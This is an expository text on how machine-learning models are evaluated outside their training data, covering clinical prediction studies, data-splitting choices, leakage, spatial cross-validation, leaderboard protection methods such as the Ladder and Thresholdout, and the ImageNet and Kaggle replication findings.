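Some clinical researchers reserve "out-of-sample" for data from a different population. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, a study of whether a computer can predict which schizophrenia patients will improve. Their data came from five international trials that compared antipsychotic drugs with a placebo. The trials had enrolled 1,962 patients, of whom 1,513 had results after four weeks. The trials covered teenagers, older adults, adults in a first episode and two groups of adults with chronic illness.

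The models used 217 predictors, such as symptom scores, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether a patient would meet a standard definition of remission. They were scored on balanced accuracy. This is the average of two shares, the share of remitting patients classified correctly and the share of non-remitting patients classified correctly, so guessing gets 0.50.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
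|---|---|---|---|
| On the training data itself | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The paper's abstract contrasts "high accuracy" within a trial with performance no better than chance outside it. The high figure, 0.72, comes from scoring the models on the patients they learned from. The score fell 12 points, to 0.60, under cross-validation within the same trial, which is ordinary overfitting. It fell only six more, to 0.54, when the models were tested on another trial. Some of those six points may also be due to selection, because the team used cross-validation to choose among 400 settings and then reported the best setting's average from that same cross-validation.

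Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons for the poor predictions in other trials. The patients may have differed too much, the trials may not have collected the right data or enough of it, or outcomes may depend on features of each trial that don't vary within it and so can't serve as predictors. The first reason looks incomplete, since they found little evidence that predictions carried over even between the most similar trials.

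In a reply, Hieronymus and colleagues argue that 217 predictors were too many for so few patients. They pooled 18 trials, including the same five, and drew both training and test patients at random from the pool, which removed any systematic difference between the two sets. With 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and treatment), the same type of model scored 0.58. When they added 184 simulated, meaningless predictors to bring the total to 217, the score fell to 0.54, the same as the original team had found across trials. Having too many predictors is therefore enough to explain the original result, without any shift between populations.

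Their best model, a combination of five methods, scored 0.63 on new patients from the pool and 0.68 on three trials that they had kept out of training and tuning. So scores don't always fall in a new population. Those three trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, which may have made prediction easier. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out that differences between trials affected the scores, that 0.68 is far from clinically useful, and that the model may mostly be picking out patients already close to remission. They chose the 33 predictors partly because these had done well in earlier and preliminary analyses, which could have raised the scores a little.

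Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results for a depression model in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*. They trained the model on 366 inpatients in Münster using only five variables, including neuroticism and general functioning, and tested it on nine other groups of patients and former patients. The correlation between predicted and actual severity ranged from 0.48 in a general population sample to 0.73 in hospital inpatients. But the model estimates how depressed people currently are, which is probably easier than predicting who will respond to a treatment.

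A good score in another population is direct evidence that the model works there. Good scores in nine varied populations make success in a tenth more plausible, if it resembles them. A bad score is harder to interpret, as the schizophrenia dispute shows, because a model that was poor to begin with will do badly everywhere. Such tests also restrict which variables developers can use. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, a study of two psychosis trials, could use only those that both trials had recorded, and may have lost useful information as a result. Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024) report in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* that researchers rarely test psychiatric models in another clinical setting.

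### Can a held-out score teach a general lesson?

In 2001, the statisticians Leo Breiman and David Cox discussed the gap between these meanings. Breiman argued that accuracy on test sets is the right criterion for judging a model, and that the theory behind this assumes only that the data are i.i.d. draws from some unknown distribution. Cox replied that it depends on what one wants to predict. He thought a black-box algorithm might be better than an explicit model of how the data arose when predicting for situations just like those in the data. But he said that prediction under "quite different conditions" becomes "more and more tentative" without some understanding of the underlying process, and Breiman agreed with that point.

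In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) think that researchers have often ignored even Breiman's one assumption since then. They suspect he took it for granted that the unknown distribution was the one he wanted to predict. They criticize cross-validation and competitions like the Netflix Challenge, in which a referee scores everyone's predictions on a hidden test set, and conclude that these methods "cannot yield generalizable lessons".

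They give two reasons. First, the population of interest may differ from the population that supplied the data. Second, both methods judge a model on a single training sample, and another sample from the same population might have produced a better or worse model.

The point about populations is correct, as the hospital with the marked X-rays illustrates, but "cannot" is too strong. A finished model's score on random draws from the population where people will use it does support a general conclusion, though only about that population. Variation between training samples matters to someone judging a method. A hospital about to install one particular model needs to know how well that model works, not how well others trained on different data might.

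Cross-validation can produce intervals for the true error that are too narrow when samples are small. Dominitz and Manski cite a simulation by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani with 90 observations and 1,000 predictors. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Researchers can correct this by widening the intervals, without giving up cross-validation.

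A reviewer of the paper objected that machine learning has "produced breakthroughs that would have been unimaginable 15 years ago". Dominitz and Manski accept that prediction in stable populations has improved remarkably, but they credit larger data sets, faster computers and new methods such as deep neural networks. They see no evidence that held-out testing contributed. That last claim is not very convincing, because researchers used held-out scores to decide which of the new methods to keep. Their worry that people mainly publish successful tests is better founded.

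### The price of statistical decision theory

As a replacement, Dominitz and Manski propose statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1930s and 1940s. The analyst first lists every "state of nature" considered possible. A state s specifies both the population that generates the training data and the population of interest, and the two may differ. A decision rule c turns a sample ψ into an action, such as treating a patient. For each state, the analyst works out the rule's expected loss over all the samples that could arise. Among several ways to combine the states, they prefer minimax regret, which picks the rule that minimises

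maxₛ ( Eₛ[ L(c(ψ), s) ] − min_d L(d, s) )

The second term is the loss from the action d that someone who knew the true state would choose. The difference is the regret, and the best rule is the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

A simplified version of their medical example shows what the method requires. A doctor must choose between monitoring patients and treating them aggressively. Monitoring is worth 1 for a healthy patient and 0 for an ill one. Treatment is worth 0.8 for everyone, because it stops the disease but has side effects, so it is better if more than 20% of patients are ill. Suppose the doctor works at hospital B, and a very large sample from hospital A shows that 10% of patients there are ill.

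If the doctor assumes that B's rate is within five points of A's, monitoring is the right choice throughout that range. If B's rate could be anything from 0% to 70%, monitoring could be worth only 0.3, a regret of 0.5, while the regret from treating everyone is at most 0.2, so minimax regret favours treating everyone over monitoring. Both cases use the same data from hospital A and differ only in the assumption about B.

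With decision theory, the doctor has to state that assumption, unlike with a cross-validation score, but the theory can't provide evidence for it. Dominitz and Manski leave the choice of assumptions to each application. In their detailed examples, they also assume that the training population and the population of interest are the same, so they don't demonstrate the method on the problem they consider most important.

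The calculations are difficult too. An analyst can approximate the expected loss in one state by simulating many samples, but has to repeat this over a grid of states, and no general procedure exists for finding the best rule. Dominitz and Manski criticise a study that used held-out data to test a model of heart-attack risk. The study had nearly 250,000 emergency visits and over 16,000 variables, and they concede that their own method is not yet computationally tractable for a problem of that kind.

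They also suggest that measuring performance across all possible populations "replaces any need for test samples". This holds only if the analyst's list includes the true state. An analyst who didn't know about the scanner mark at hospital A would be unlikely to list a state in which the mark no longer predicts the label, but a few hundred labelled images from hospital B would expose the problem. For most evaluators, the practical approach is to list how the target population could differ, as decision theory requires, and then collect test data from it where possible.

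### Questions for a claim of out-of-sample success

1. **What was the data outside of?** It might be outside the fitting, outside everything the developers could have known, or outside the original population. A report that only uses the phrase "out-of-sample" may mean any of these.
2. **Did the data exist when the developers fixed the model?** If it did, ask what they already knew about it. A plan registered before they had access is useful evidence. Chekroud and colleagues registered theirs in August 2016 and received the trial data the following January.
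3. **How many models or strategies did they try, and did this score help to choose the winner?** The number should include attempts that they abandoned and never reported.
4. **Which score are they comparing it with?** A fall from the training score mixes overfitting with any effect of a new population. A fall from the score on untouched data of the original kind is much more informative.
5. **How many separate populations or periods does the result cover?** Twenty comparisons between five trials are still only five trials, and fifty years of share prices are a single history.
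6. **Where will people use the model, and how might that place differ from those in the test?** If nobody can answer, the score applies only to the population that supplied the test data.
7. **What has changed since the test?** This includes changes that the result itself may have caused, as when traders read about a profitable strategy and start to use it.

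## Splitting the data to match the intended use

Most evaluators have one dataset and no new data from the setting where people will use the model, so they hold back part of the dataset to represent future cases. How well the held-back part represents those cases depends on how it relates to the training data. If the model will be used on new patients but every test patient also appears in the training set, the test is easier than the task the model will face in use.

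Developers usually pick test items at random, but they can also hold back whole groups of related items, the most recent items, or everything from certain sites. For an X-ray archive from several hospitals, the options compare as follows.

| How developers split the archive | Future cases the test imitates | Cases it cannot imitate |
|---|---|---|
| At random, image by image | More images of the same patients, from the same hospitals and years | New patients, if many patients have several images |
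| By patient | New patients at the same hospitals in the same years | Later years and other hospitals |
| By date | Images from the same hospitals soon after the training period | Changes that come later, and other hospitals |
| By hospital | Patients at a new hospital that resembles those in the archive | Hospitals unlike any in the archive, and later years |

### Random splits and related items

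Suppose a news archive covers 10,000 events with ten near-identical articles on each, and developers train a model to fill in words missing from an article. They randomly put 80% of the articles in the training set and the rest in the test set. For each test article, an average of about seven of the nine other articles on the same event are in the training set, and the chance that none are is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. The model can fill in the name of an election winner because the name appeared in about seven training articles, so the score measures how well the model recalls known events, and it could still do very badly on next week's news.

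The score is still a fair estimate of how well the model would do on an eleventh article about one of those events. A random split estimates performance on new items that are related to the training data in the same way the test items are. If the items are unrelated, as when each patient has one image, a random split is the right choice for estimating performance on new cases from the same source.

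The developers of the news test could split the data by event, putting all stories about 8,000 events in the training set and all stories about 2,000 others in the test set. The score would then measure how well the model handles events that are new to it. Removing only exact copies would not fix the test, because editors reword each other's stories. Language models trained on much of the web have the same problem on a larger scale.

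The error bar needs the same correction. The usual standard error formula assumes independent items. For 20,000 test articles at 80% accuracy, it gives 0.28 percentage points. But if the model tends to get all ten articles on an event right or all ten wrong, the test contains only about 2,000 independent results, and the standard error is closer to 0.9 points.

### Splitting by patient or author

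In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. They used a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 per patient. The first version of the paper described a random split but did not mention keeping each patient's images together. If 70% of the images are randomly assigned to the training set, then for a test image from a patient with four images, there is a 97% chance that the training set contains at least one of the other three. The network could then recognise the patient by the shape of their ribs or an implant and repeat the diagnosis it had learned for them, which would not help it diagnose new patients.

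A later version of the CheXNet paper puts each patient in only one set. For pneumonia, the training set has 28,744 patients, the validation set 1,672 and the test set 389. The paper still reports better results than earlier work on all 14 diseases, so the network's advantage evidently didn't depend on patient overlap. *Large Scale Automated Reading of Frontal and Lateral Chest X-Rays* (2018) points out that another group, which reported better results than CheXNet, had again split the images at random without keeping patients apart. Some of that group's improvement may therefore have come from recognising patients.

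The right group to hold back depends on what will be new when people use the model. For a program that grades essays, it is probably all the essays by certain writers, since a model can learn a writer's style along with the grades that writer tends to get. If doctors will use a model only on follow-up X-rays of patients already in the archive, the same patients should appear in both the training and test sets, with their later images in the test set.

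Splitting the data by patient does not detect whether a model relies on features that all the patients share. The model that relied on the scanner mark at hospital A would do just as well on new patients from A as on the patients it was trained on.

### Why a mismatched test set counts as leakage

Leakage usually means that information from the test set has reached the model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use the word more broadly. They define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Their eight types fall into three families:

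- **The training and test sets are not cleanly separate.** Researchers may have no test set at all, prepare both sets together (for example, by filling in missing values from the pooled data), choose input variables using both, or leave duplicates in both.
- **The model uses inputs it should not have.** One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
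- **The test set does not come from the distribution of interest.** It may contain data from before the training period when the task is to predict the future, it may contain items related to the training items, or it may be an unrepresentative sample.

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gave a total of 329. The later count seems stricter. The 2022 version included all 62 papers from one radiology review, for example, while a running list on Princeton University's page of the same name includes only 16. By May 2024 that list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

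These totals don't measure how common leakage is, because the reviews are not a representative sample of research. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. In their own review of research on predicting civil wars, every paper they found that claimed complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method, had leakage. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

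The third family is unusual because a test set can belong to it even if no test item has influenced the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because they think that, like the others, it arises from a spurious correlation and produces a score that is too high for the claim. In one of their examples, a study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but its training and test sets contained images of the same patients. Another study, on autism diagnosis, left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest.

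Under this definition, whether a split leaks depends on what the researchers claim. Kapoor and Narayanan accept related items in both sets if the claim is about cases with the same relationships. By the same reasoning, the 95% score at hospital A involves leakage if the paper is about hospitals in general, but not if it is about hospital A.

This rule is useful for reviewers, who have to compare the test with the claim anyway, but one word now covers two faults that need different remedies. A test set that influenced the model needs better separation from the training data, while one from the wrong population needs to be replaced.

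### Splitting by date, and seven language tasks

A split by date puts the oldest data in the training set and the newest in the test set, so the test imitates the period just after the training data ends. A test covering three months provides little evidence about the third year of use, and it can miss a sudden change. Related items can also fall on both sides of the cut-off. Articles about an election on 31 December will continue to appear in January, so developers with a news archive may need to split by event as well as by date.

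Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, tested how well different splits predict performance on new text. On seven language tasks, they compared random splits with two deliberately difficult kinds. One put the longest sentences in the test set. The other, which they call adversarial, made the training and test sets as different as possible by testing on a randomly chosen sentence and its nearest neighbours, according to a numerical measure of similarity. They then scored the models on new samples of the kind of text that users would expect the models to handle.

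Six of the tasks have scores on a common scale, the percentage of a simple baseline's errors that the model removes.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New sample | Source of the new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 96.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 92.7 | Another news source |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 52.7 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 | Another book collection |
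| Detecting swapped words | 80.8 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 45.0 | Another book collection |
| Writing headlines | 9.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 6.9 | A later year |
| Predicting emojis | 12.5 | 19.6 | −4.0 | 9.1 | The next day |
| Classifying news | 68.1 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 | The last year of the data |

The random split gave overly optimistic scores on all six tasks and on the seventh, judging translation quality. Random splits can also lead to choosing the wrong model. When the team removed the final layer of the program that labels parts of speech, its score fell from 96.2 to 95.2 on the random splits but rose from 92.7 to 93.0 on the new sample.

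Søgaard and colleagues describe the new samples as coming from the same domain as the training data. Other researchers would call a different newspaper or book collection a distribution shift, and the two largest drops in the table occurred on the different book collection. The three tasks with later text from the same source better isolate the effect of time. Scores on those tasks fell by about 3 to 6 points, which for headlines and emojis was more than a quarter of an already low score.

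On average, the adversarial splits came closest to the results on new samples. They were too optimistic on four of the seven tasks and too pessimistic on three, so a developer can't treat such a score as a worst case. The score also depends heavily on the splitting method. *Splytters* (2026), a paper on a software library with 31 ways to divide a data set, gives a toy example in which a classifier is 98% accurate on a random split and 59% to 91% accurate on five adversarial ones. Søgaard and colleagues' results support their recommendation to collect several independent test sets and use difficult splits only when that isn't feasible.

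### A dispute over maps

Environmental scientists disagree about whether to test maps by region. They often measure something at scattered places, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) tried this for forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare, in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They combined measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into about 60,000 squares one kilometre wide.

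They scored the model by R², roughly the share of the variation in biomass that its predictions account for. In cross-validation with ten random folds, R² was 0.53. It fell to 0.14 when they grouped neighbouring squares into 44 clusters and held out one cluster at a time. The typical error was then 26% of the average biomass, hardly better than the 27.7% from predicting the average everywhere.

Ploton and colleagues also tested single squares after removing all training data within a set distance of each one. R² was 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 at 50 km, and practically zero beyond 100 km. A model given only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the one with satellite and climate data. They concluded that the full model was mostly inferring a square's location and predicting a biomass close to that of its neighbours. This works only near measured forest, because biomass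 is correlated over distances of up to about 120 km.

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied that a map of a sampled region includes the places next to the measured ones. Testing only on distant places leaves out these places, where prediction is easier, so it makes the map look less accurate than it is.

They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could compare each method's error estimate with a model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 training squares that were evenly spread, randomly spread or clustered, and repeated this 500 times for each layout. Random cross-validation was almost unbiased when the squares were evenly or randomly spread, but too optimistic when they were clustered. The spatial methods were too pessimistic in all three layouts. Only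 testing on a separate random sample from the whole mapped area was unbiased in every layout.

The two sets of results are compatible. The African measurements came in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues' own simulation suggests that random folds overestimate accuracy in that situation. But the R² of 0.14 doesn't apply to the whole African map either, because parts of it lie close to measured forest. Ploton and colleagues also mapped the R² to expect at each place, given its distance from the nearest measurement. These local values are more informative for someone using the African map than either overall figure.

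In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) use this idea about distance to choose the split. They first calculate how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point, then choose folds so that the distances between test points and training points have a similar distribution. The result resembles a random split when the measurements are evenly spread and a spatial split when there are large gaps between them.

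They repeated the Amazon simulation and added two layouts, one that left part of the area unsampled and one in which the model had to predict for an entirely new region. Their method gave reliable estimates in every layout except the new region, where even spatial cross-validation, which is usually too pessimistic, was too optimistic. The new region had conditions that the model had not met in training, and no way of dividing the old data could reproduce them. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend limiting both the map and its stated accuracy to places that resemble the training data.

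The spatial tests in this dispute often underestimated performance, which qualifies Kapoor and Narayanan's view that a test set from the wrong distribution leads to overestimates. A harder test is therefore not always better. The evaluator first has to describe the target distribution, including how near its cases will be to the training data, and then choose a split that resembles it. For example, a company that sells a diagnostic model to new hospitals should hold back whole hospitals, while a hospital that builds a model for its own new patients should hold back patients, preferably the most recent ones.

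### Training on the same subset, the others or all

If a model does badly on a hospital that the developers held back, its patients may differ from those in the training data, or they may simply be hard to diagnose. Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *SOAK*, propose a comparison that helps to separate these explanations. The name stands for "Same/Other/All K-fold cross-validation", and for a set of hospitals it works like this:

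1. Divide each hospital's data into ten folds, and take one fold from hospital B as the test set.
2. Train a "same" model on B's other nine folds.
3. Train an "other" model on the corresponding nine folds from every hospital except B.
4. Train an "all" model on both of these training sets together.
5. Score all three models on the test set, then repeat for every fold and every hospital.

The three models are tested on the same cases, so a difference between their scores can't be due to some cases being harder. If even the "same" model does badly, B's cases are probably hard to predict from the available inputs, or B has too little data. If the "same" model does well and the "other" model doesn't, the patterns at B probably differ from those elsewhere. If the "all" model does best, the hospitals are similar enough for pooling their data to help.

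Chekroud and colleagues' schizophrenia study already included both "same" models, trained on data from the trial they were tested on, and "other" models, trained on different trials. Even the "same" models did only modestly better than chance, so differences between trials explain at most part of the poor predictions.

The "other" model often has more training data, which complicates the comparison. Hocking (2024), in the slides *Same vs. other cross-validation*, expects the "all" model to do best if the subsets are alike, followed by whichever of the remaining two has more data. If the subsets differ, the "same" model should do best and the "other" model clearly worst. He also trains some models on reduced samples to check how much of a difference in performance is due to the amount of data.

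Hocking and colleagues applied the method to 20 data sets and found similar subsets in half of them. For predicting autism diagnoses from a US survey, pooling the 2019 and 2020 answers lowered the error by only 0.03 percentage points. For detecting burned forest in satellite images of four fires, pooling the images raised the error by 3 to 4 points. Data sets that look alike to a person can still differ a lot. In a test with two collections of upright handwritten digits, models trained on one collection and tested on the other had an error rate about 37 to 39 points higher than models trained and tested on the same collection.

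Eleven of the data sets were benchmarks that came already divided into training and test sets. In nine, the two parts were similar, as expected from a random split. In the other two, one of spoken vowels and one of handwritten Japanese characters, training on one part and testing on the other raised the error by 5 to 25 points. A benchmark's official test set therefore doesn't always come from the same distribution as its training set.

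The subsets in this method don't replace the groups in a grouped split. To label trees in satellite images, for example, people draw an outline around an area and give every pixel inside it the same label. Hocking and colleagues suggest keeping each outline within a single fold and treating larger regions as the subsets. Otherwise the "same" model could train on pixels next to the test pixels, which would make the regions look more different than they are.

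All the comparisons between subsets used a linear model, and a more flexible one might transfer better or worse. The significance tests probably also overstate significance, since the ten folds share most of their training data. The method's main limitation is that it can only compare subsets that already have labelled data. In one application, the team used sonar images of four rivers in the southern United States to find possible sturgeon spawning sites. On the Chickasawhay River, models trained on the other three rivers had an AUC below 0.5, so they tended to rank unsuitable sites above suitable ones. A team with data from only those three rivers could not have measured this.

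## Keeping the test set out of development

Even a test set that matches the intended use gives an unbiased estimate only if it had no influence on the model. Developers can break this condition without training on any test items if they score a model on the test set, change something, score it again and keep the better version. By Sarle's rule, the test set has then become a validation set. Repeatedly consulting one test set leads developers to choices that suit its chance features, which is called adaptive overfitting.

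### The best of 100 guessers

Suppose 100 models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Every model has a true accuracy of 50%, and the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best model should score about 54%. Someone who sees only that score and its error bar will conclude that the model beats chance. On 1,000 new questions, it would score about 50%.

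Adding more independent guessers raises the best score only slightly, to about 56% with 10,000 guessers. Test scores overstate accuracy much more when developers use them to build the next model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions in which a participant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and then answers each question as the majority of the kept sets did. The kept sets average slightly more than half right on these particular questions, and the vote combines their small advantages. On the 1,000 questions above, 100 random submissions would give a combined score of about 57%, and 1,000 submissions about 71%, though the true accuracy would still be 50%.

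Analysts can do something similar without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 variables, none of them related to the label. The analyst picked the variables that correlated best with the label in the training data, dropped any whose correlation the held-out data didn't confirm, and combined the rest into a classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, although no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new data. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the same held-out data to pick the variables and to test the classifier.

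### The Ladder

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, divides each test set in two. Scores on the public part appear on a leaderboard during the competition, and scores on the private part decide the winner at the end. This protects the final ranking but not the public one, which participants can consult again and again. Blum and Hardt's Ladder protects the public leaderboard by showing a new score only when it is clearly an improvement:

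1. The organiser fixes a step size, such as one percentage point, and the program stores each team's best score so far.
2. A team submits its answers, and the program scores them against the hidden labels.
3. If the score beats the stored one by more than a step, the program shows it, rounded to the nearest step, and stores it as the new best.
4. Otherwise the program shows the old best score again.

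A team with a displayed score of 80% still sees 80% after submitting a model that scores 80.6%. If its next model scores 81.4%, it sees 81%. The displayed score can rise at most 100 times, however often the team submits, and small chance differences between submissions stay hidden.

For k submissions and n test items, Blum and Hardt prove that the gap between the Ladder's displayed score and the true accuracy of the best submission is, with high probability, at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack makes the gap grow like √(k/n). Going from 1,000 submissions to a million therefore raises the Ladder's bound by about a quarter, while the gap under the attack grows about thirtyfold, unless the score reaches 100% first. Halving the Ladder's bound takes eight times as many test items. No method can achieve a bound below the order of √(log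 k / n), so there may be room to improve on the Ladder.

A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so they also give a version that tests whether a new submission beats the old one by more than one standard error of the difference. They call this test a heuristic. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the top ten hardly changed. That competition had already shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence only that the Ladder doesn't disrupt an honest contest. Support for its benefit comes from the proof and from a simulated attack, in which the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance.

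The Ladder gives a team no information about submissions that don't beat its best score, which makes it harder to learn from failed ideas. It also assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

### The reusable holdout

Researchers often want to check many things besides which model is best. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout lets them do this through a program called Thresholdout. They can do anything with the training data but never see the held-out data.

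1. The analyst submits a question that has an average as its answer, such as the accuracy of a model.
2. The program computes that average on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the training figure was about right.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out figure, again with noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
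5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that depend very little on any one person's record. Here it keeps the answers from depending much on any one held-out item, so the analyst can't fit a model to those items. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, the number of held-out items, as long as the number of questions that expose overfitting grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a rival method, points to this limit.

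The guaranteed version needs about seven million held-out items per unit of budget to answer 1,000 questions within five points of the truth with 95% probability, according to the formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof. They say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser settings in their own experiment. With those settings, Thresholdout removed the false 63%. When 20 of the 10,000 variables did carry some information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

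### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with new images

These results show how much harm reusing a test set can do, but developers don't usually submit random answers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. They followed the original procedure for each.

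For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the original dataset, and two of the team's graduate students did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for images from a similar period and paid online workers to select those that showed the right object, which produced a set of 10,000 images. The ImageNet set they replicated was officially the validation set, but most papers had used it for both development and testing.

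Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Write S for the old test set, D for the distribution it came from, S′ and D′ for the new ones, and L for a model's error rate. Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. With the signs arranged so that a positive part makes the new result worse, the split is

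L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

- The adaptivity gap, L(D) − L(S), is how much worse the model does on the old distribution than on the old test set. Reuse of the test set makes it larger.
- The distribution gap, L(D′) − L(D), is how much harder the new distribution is for the model than the old one.
- The generalization gap, L(S′) − L(D′), is the luck of the draw in the new test set.

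The generalization gap can't explain the fall. All the models existed before the new images were chosen, so the gap can only come from sampling error, which for 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence.

Nobody can observe L(D) or L(D′), so the other two gaps can't be separated for a single model. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models from different years. Later models come after more rounds of tuning on the same test set. Their lead over earlier models grew on the new images, when it should have shrunk if part of it came from adaptive overfitting. The best ImageNet model led AlexNet, a much older network, by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the models, each point gained on the old set went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the order of the models hardly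 changed.

They also found that tiny changes in how a test set is built could produce a fall this large. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, removed mislabelled images from each, and varied only how often workers had to have selected an image for it to be included. Workers had selected the original images 71% of the time on average.

| How the team chose the new images | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
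|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The main results come from the set that matched the original selection rates. Since the choice of images alone changed accuracy by 14 points, an unintended difference in how the images were chosen is a plausible cause of the whole drop.

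The slopes are a little weaker as evidence than they look, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If harder images double every model's error rate, a model with 2% errors loses two points and one with 10% loses ten. The slope is then 2 without any overfitting, and a small amount of overfitting could go unnoticed. Recht and colleagues got a better fit after converting accuracies to positions on a bell curve, which stretches the scale near 100%. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model fell by 0.45, the same as a network that started at 88.5%. The best ImageNet model fell by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.32. Later models lost about as much as early ones or slightly more, which still rules out large adaptive overfitting that built up over the years.

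Reuse could still have inflated every model's score by the same number of points, because that would not change the slopes. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing it probably requires a new test set from exactly the old distribution. ImageNet's creators could have provided one by randomly splitting a larger test set and hiding half of it for several years, but apparently nobody did.

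### Noise in the matching

Noisy selection rates caused much of the ImageNet drop. Only about ten workers had judged each image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain the effect with coins in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Suppose you have a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones, and you flip every coin ten times. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times and look rigged, but in the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time.

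The raw Flickr images were like the fair coins because they were, on average, less recognisable than ImageNet's, which had already been through a selection. A high selection rate from ten workers was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image with the same rate. Engstrom and colleagues showed each image in both sets to 40 new workers, who selected 85.2% of the original images and 80.7% of the new ones. The new images were thus about five points harder to recognise than the originals, although they had seemed two points easier.

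After adjusting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop. The correction supports the view that a small, unintended shift caused most of the drop. It also removes one argument against adaptive overfitting, since the corrected slope is 1.01 (plus or minus 0.09), no longer clearly above 1. The remaining 3.6 points could come from reuse, from other differences between the images, or from noise that the correction missed, such as some workers being stricter than others. Unless those other differences made the new images easier, reuse accounts for a few points of the drop at most.

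### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions come close to the experiment that ImageNet lacked. The test set is usually split at random into public and private parts, so the two have the same distribution, and a difference between a model's scores on them must come from reuse of the public part or from chance. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

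They found little adaptive overfitting. In nearly all of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores rose together. The differences between the two scores were typically below one point, even among the top tenth of submissions. They were somewhat larger in that group, as one would expect if those submissions were the most closely fitted to the public part. Many differences were larger than chance alone would produce, but with test sets of 100,000 items or more, even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

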